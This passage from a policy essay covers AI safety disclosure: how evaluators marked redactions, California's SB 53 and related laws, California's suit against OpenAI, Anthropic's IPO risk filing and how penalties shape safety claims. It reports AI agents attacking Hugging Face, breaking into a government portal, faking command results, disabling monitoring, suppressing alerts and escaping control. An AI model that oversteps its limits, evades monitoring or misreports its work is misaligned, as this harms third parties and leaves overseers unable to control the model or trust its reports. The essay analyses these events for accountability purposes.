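Developers have a legitimate interest in secrecy. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The concern is realistic, since METR has assessed both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Even the evaluators accept in their letter redactions that protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety.

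Some of the proposed remedies would weaken the evaluations. One would have company employees observe evaluators as they work, which could stop staff from speaking freely. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If five developers each wanted four evaluating organisations, and no organisation could work for two developers at once, they would need 20 organisations. A cooling-off period for individuals who handled secrets would protect much the same information and let the rest of their organisation work elsewhere.

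The argument has limits, because secret information can also matter for safety. OpenAI removed some figures on the length of the transcripts. Such figures might help a competitor, but they also bear on how much work the agents put into the attack. In those cases, it can help to show the details to a limited audience. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a shorter version to the public. Under Transluce's agreement, the board committee gets the full report. A regulator would be a stronger check because it isn't part of the company.

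Secrecy also can't justify every change a company asks for, since emphasis and tone aren't trade secrets. A company may point out that a sentence is unfair or mistaken, but an evaluator could publish such comments and its replies beside the report so readers can see what changed. Secrecy doesn't justify a ban on all results about internal models either, since an evaluator could often report that an unnamed model hid its mistakes without explaining how the company built it.

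### How to show what a redaction removed

METR and Redwood handled OpenAI's redactions in ways that other evaluators could copy. They put paraphrases of the agents' reasoning in curly brackets to distinguish them from the agents' own words, and used angle brackets to mark uncertain passages within the paraphrases. They wrote "[big]" where a number in an agent's name was secret. In several footnotes, they explained which detail was missing and why. At the top of the report, they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

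Their estimate of missing data shows how much this helps. The containers, or closed environments, in which the agents ran sometimes reset and erased part of the record. One calculation suggested that 7.5% of the agents' running time had been lost this way. The researchers thought that was too high, for reasons OpenAI made them withhold, and put the loss at 3–4%. Readers can see that the researchers roughly halved the figure for undisclosed reasons. They can also compare both estimates with the random sample, in which two of 100 messages clearly came from lost periods. The sample is small, but it fits the lower estimate better.

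Tesla's redacted crash reports gave readers much less information because the company withheld the whole written account. A line such as "remote operator in control; details withheld" would have revealed the cause without exposing any technical secrets.

A summary of redactions is only as reliable as the evaluator who writes it, and the company sees the wording before publication. METR and Redwood reduced this problem by agreeing to say in their opening statement whether OpenAI had removed important information that the two sides could not agree how to describe. If OpenAI had insisted on removing a major finding without any mention of it, the evaluators would have had to change that statement.

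## Reporting laws and penalties for misleading safety claims

METR and Redwood could tell readers about OpenAI's redactions but could not overrule them. A government can order a company to hand over records, fine it or sue it. Robotaxi operators have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021, and California, New York and the European Union now have reporting laws for AI developers.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they report | Deadline | Largest penalty | What the public sees |
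|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, transparency report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; more detail from those with yearly revenue above $500 million ("large" developers) | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk assessments, results and the role of outside evaluators | At or before release | $1 million per violation, for large developers | The report, with an explanation of any redactions |
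| SB 53, internal-use summary | Large developers | Catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same | Nothing |
| SB 53, incident report | All developers above the computing threshold | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 |
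| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Safety framework and incidents | 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The framework |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | A detailed model report and serious incidents | Report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Sometimes a summary |

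### What companies must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. In the bill, lawmakers wrote that developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 lets developers include the required transparency report in their system cards.

In 2025 OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, whether a model counts as frontier depends on the amount of computing used to train it, including later fine-tuning, rather than on the developer's judgement. This measure is harder to manipulate, but outsiders can rarely check it because computing power is among the subjects on which developers disclose least.

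The law also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. A chatbot that harmed a thousand users in separate incidents would fall outside this definition, as would made-up facts, political bias and much else that OpenAI and Anthropic report on their hubs. Robotaxis and warehouse robots are mostly outside it too.

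Even for catastrophic risk, SB 53 lets the company choose the tests. The company must summarise the assessments that its own framework calls for, so one with a vague framework can comply and still tell readers little. If a framework named its tests and pass marks, readers would notice a missing result, much as they would with a registered drug trial. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that thresholds in these frameworks are rarely quantitative.

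The rules on changes are more useful. Large developers must follow the framework they publish and review it every year. Within 30 days of a material change, they must publish the new version and justify the change. Before this, someone who read only the latest framework could not tell that a company had dropped a pledge.

SB 53 also lets developers redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Under a similar rule for federal crash reports, Tesla would have had to explain each missing account.

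### Reports that only officials read

Much of the information SB 53 requires goes to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. Large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, and an analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal of that requirement among several changes that narrowed the law. The public most needs information about internal use, because system cards usually appear after a company's staff have started using a model.

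Companies must also report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three count only if there is death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The agents faked the results of some of their commands, so the fourth category might apply, but OpenAI could argue that the deception was not aimed at its monitoring or did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 quite possibly did not require OpenAI to report an attack by about 700 agents on another company. OpenAI announced the attack anyway on July 21, the day after it identified its agents as the probable source.

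The 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers an incident. Anthropic's faulty tests began in April 2026, but if the company noticed them only in late July, a report within 15 days of that would have been on time, even if the tests had met the definition of a reportable incident. A company that rarely checks its logs can therefore report an incident later than one that checks them daily and still meet the deadline.

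The European rules are broader. Most large developers follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, that commits them to giving the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks. They publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce those risks. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably come under the five-day rule if the model were on sale in Europe. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers.

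New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that made it similar to California's law. It applies from January 1, 2027, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Employees can also tell officials what a company leaves out of its safety reports. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for taking evidence of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection. The law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, so an OpenAI engineer who took such evidence to Apollo Research could not rely on this protection.

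### Auditors must register, but few companies need one

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state, and bars unregistered auditors from selling one from January 1, 2029. SB 813 sets criteria for an optional higher tier, the independent verification organisation. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a published jailbreak score is accurate would count only if compliance with a state law depended on it.

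According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, accept a job if a financial or other interest would likely impair their objectivity, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months.

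These rules resemble Gujarat's before the experiment, when the state certified auditors but factories picked and paid them. Regulators could interpret California's rules on auditors' interests to cover an ordinary fee, but they are unlikely to, because that would put most auditors out of business.

The larger gap is that neither law requires developers to get an audit. According to California Legislature staff, SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but an amendment removed the requirement. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Companies can still choose to assess themselves instead of being audited. They have an incentive to be audited because it may reduce their liability for harm, but that also gives them a reason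 to want a lenient audit.

However, SB 1119, signed that month, will require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

The rest of California's rules may become stricter. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that brought some of the auditing deadlines forward by about a year and raised the idea of placing verification organisations inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI had supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed them, arguing that California was writing its own audit rules while national and international standards were still developing.

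At the federal level, the companies have made promises instead. On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary commitment to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported at the time that it also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord sets no penalty for a company that has neither.

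### The ban on false statements

SB 53 bars any developer above the computing threshold from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. The ban covers statements outside formal reports, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview.

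The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Lawmakers added this exception late, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The statute's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), names only large developers, so smaller ones are subject to the ban but not to this fine. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* adds that only the state's attorney general enforces the law, and that it would lapse if Congress overrode state AI laws.

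A fine of $1 million is tiny for these companies. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The EU's maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in yearly revenue would be €600 million. But the AI Act fines developers for breaching their duties or giving the Commission misleading answers, not directly for misleading the public.

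### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16, 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing and testing models unsafely.

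Both laws apply to any business, so the state doesn't have to show that the attack on Hugging Face fits SB 53's definition of an incident. It also doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, because under the Unfair Competition Law it is enough that the public was likely to be misled.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's claim that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew its assurance was doubtful, but if it missed them, the assurance may have been sincere, though wrong.

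OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have encountered. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations. He denied that the company had stonewalled investigators and said it had found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal.

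The suit's most widely repeated figure comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office wrote of "at least 80 cyber incidents". The figure counts the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks, and both phrases blur that distinction.

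California and OpenAI also disagree about access to records. Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September as part of what the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) calls a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. According to the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop and repeated in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI sent little beyond what was already public, some "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. Bonta's office also told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

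A lawsuit could open those records. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. But such cases often settle first, as Tesla's settlements show. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained in an August 4 letter that OpenAI had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking, and without confirming that the environment was isolated.

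Florida also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1, and its attorney general alleges that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit relies on Florida's deceptive trade practices act, among other laws, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The case concerns harm to users, including children, so it tests claims about the product rather than claims about the laboratory.

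In its case against OpenAI, California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher, because judges can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits and change how it operates, which could cost far more than any fine. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

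### Tesla's Autopilot name

In 2022, the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since the cars need a driver who pays attention. In December 2025, an administrative law judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV adopted the finding but held off on the suspensions to give Tesla time to change its marketing.

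While the DMV case was pending, Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. It also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the company's licences. Tesla then went to court to have the DMV's finding overturned.

The threat probably worked because a month without sales in a state that buys so many Teslas would have cost the company much more than most fines. The new wording is also better for drivers, who need to know that the system requires supervision. But the case covered only product names, not the safety page, where Tesla continued to compare its airbag crashes with crashes that needed a tow truck.

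### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Under US law, a company that sells shares to the public must file a prospectus, and investors can recover losses caused by a material misstatement or omission in it without proving intent. Anthropic therefore has to describe its important risks to investors, who can sue if it leaves one out.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is more than 90 pages long. The table compares some of its warnings with what the company has told the public. The warnings are as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

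| Subject | To investors | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Time for testing | New models could arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them | It will take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe |
| Release decisions | It cannot guarantee that it will identify the capabilities it should restrict | System cards give a definite ruling on each threshold |
| Misaligned behaviour | Models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" | The August risk report rates this risk "low" |
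| Money | Revenue varies with use while many costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its finances | It "will not bend to either business or political pressure" |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promises about time and pressure in a message he published on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the message.

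Most of these pairs don't contradict each other. A low risk is still possible, and a definite ruling can still be wrong. The first pair is harder to reconcile. If Anthropic will always take the time it needs, new models can arrive too fast for it to test only if it doesn't fully control its own pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company won't slow down on its own and expects the whole industry to do so together. Amodei's message doesn't mention that condition.

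Anthropic also faces financial pressure. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can afford a delay, but a long one would be expensive.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger of AI a good deal compared with what the company says elsewhere, mentions existential risk only briefly, and treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Like the public statements, the prospectus was written for an audience, and Anthropic wanted investors to see a normal company.

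Jay Ritter, who studies new listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Lawyers write them to protect the company, so they can include both remote and likely risks, usually without probabilities. The August risk report was more informative about likelihood because it gave a rating and changed it. But the filing includes facts that no system card would contain, such as the company's warning that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic incident.

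Anthropic shareholders who want more disclosure will have trouble voting for it, because the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Public investors can sue, however, and their right to sue now covers the company's public safety claims as well as its filings, if a false claim moves the share price.

### Whether penalties make claims truer or vaguer

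The argument for penalties is that a misleading safety figure brings in customers, and a company that faces no consequences for it has little reason to correct it. Reuters reported Benedetti's correction of Tesla's figures in May 2026, and five months later Tesla's page still had the same kind of comparison.

The case against penalties for misleading safety claims is that a company can avoid them by saying less. Suppose a robot maker expects $10 million in extra sales from falsely advertising its robot as "five times safer", and $4 million from saying only that it "puts safety first". The false claim carries a 20% chance of a fine. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost is $200,000 and the company makes the claim. If the fine is $50 million, the expected cost is $10 million and the company uses the slogan instead.

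Suppose a competitor's robot really is five times safer. This is difficult to prove in court, and the company estimates that it has a 15% chance of losing. After the expected cost of $7.5 million, the claim would bring in only $2.5 million of its original $10 million, which is less than the slogan would bring. The large fine therefore deters the true claim as well as the false one.

A good-faith exception is meant to fix this. If it cuts the honest company's chance of losing to 5%, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million, and publishing the figure is worthwhile again. But a company can often be sincere because it hasn't looked for problems. One that never measured how its robot behaves around kneeling workers can say in good faith that it knows of no problem. The exception works best alongside a duty to test. SB 53 imposes a weak one by requiring large developers to carry out the assessments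 described in their own frameworks.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing, penalties for half-truths can lead some companies to publish nothing. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to issue transparency reports. Tesla has no such duty, so if it faced heavy penalties over its safety page, it could take the page down. Outsiders would then lose the mileage figures that let them recalculate its claims.

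Penalties can also discourage companies from admitting safety problems. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The complaint also cites a research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Prosecutors have to use the evidence they have, but a lawyer at another AI company who reads the complaint will probably advise against publishing similar findings. Courts can reduce this effect by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

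### Whether private reports can correct public ones

Confidential reporting avoids that problem because a company can tell a regulator bad news without telling its customers or competitors. Aviation offers some evidence that confidentiality makes people more candid. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The scheme receives many thousands of reports a year.

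NASA also removes the names and publishes the reports so other pilots can learn from them. That works less well for AI because perhaps half a dozen companies build the most advanced models, so a description of an incident would often identify the company. California's yearly summary will give only anonymous, aggregated information.

Suppose a developer tells the Office of Emergency Services that its agents have twice switched off their monitoring, while its public hub still reports that monitors catch 99% of misbehaviour. Officials would know the hub was misleading, but customers would still rely on it. SB 53 lets the office pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but the clause doesn't mention the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which only staff with a specific need may see. Unless those staff include the attorney general's lawyers, the officials who can punish a misleading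 statement may never see the summary that proves it was misleading.

A regulator could close this gap without publishing the report, by comparing each confidential summary with the company's public claims and ordering a correction where they conflict. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes crash reports, which let two outside readers find injury cases missing from Waymo's dashboard.
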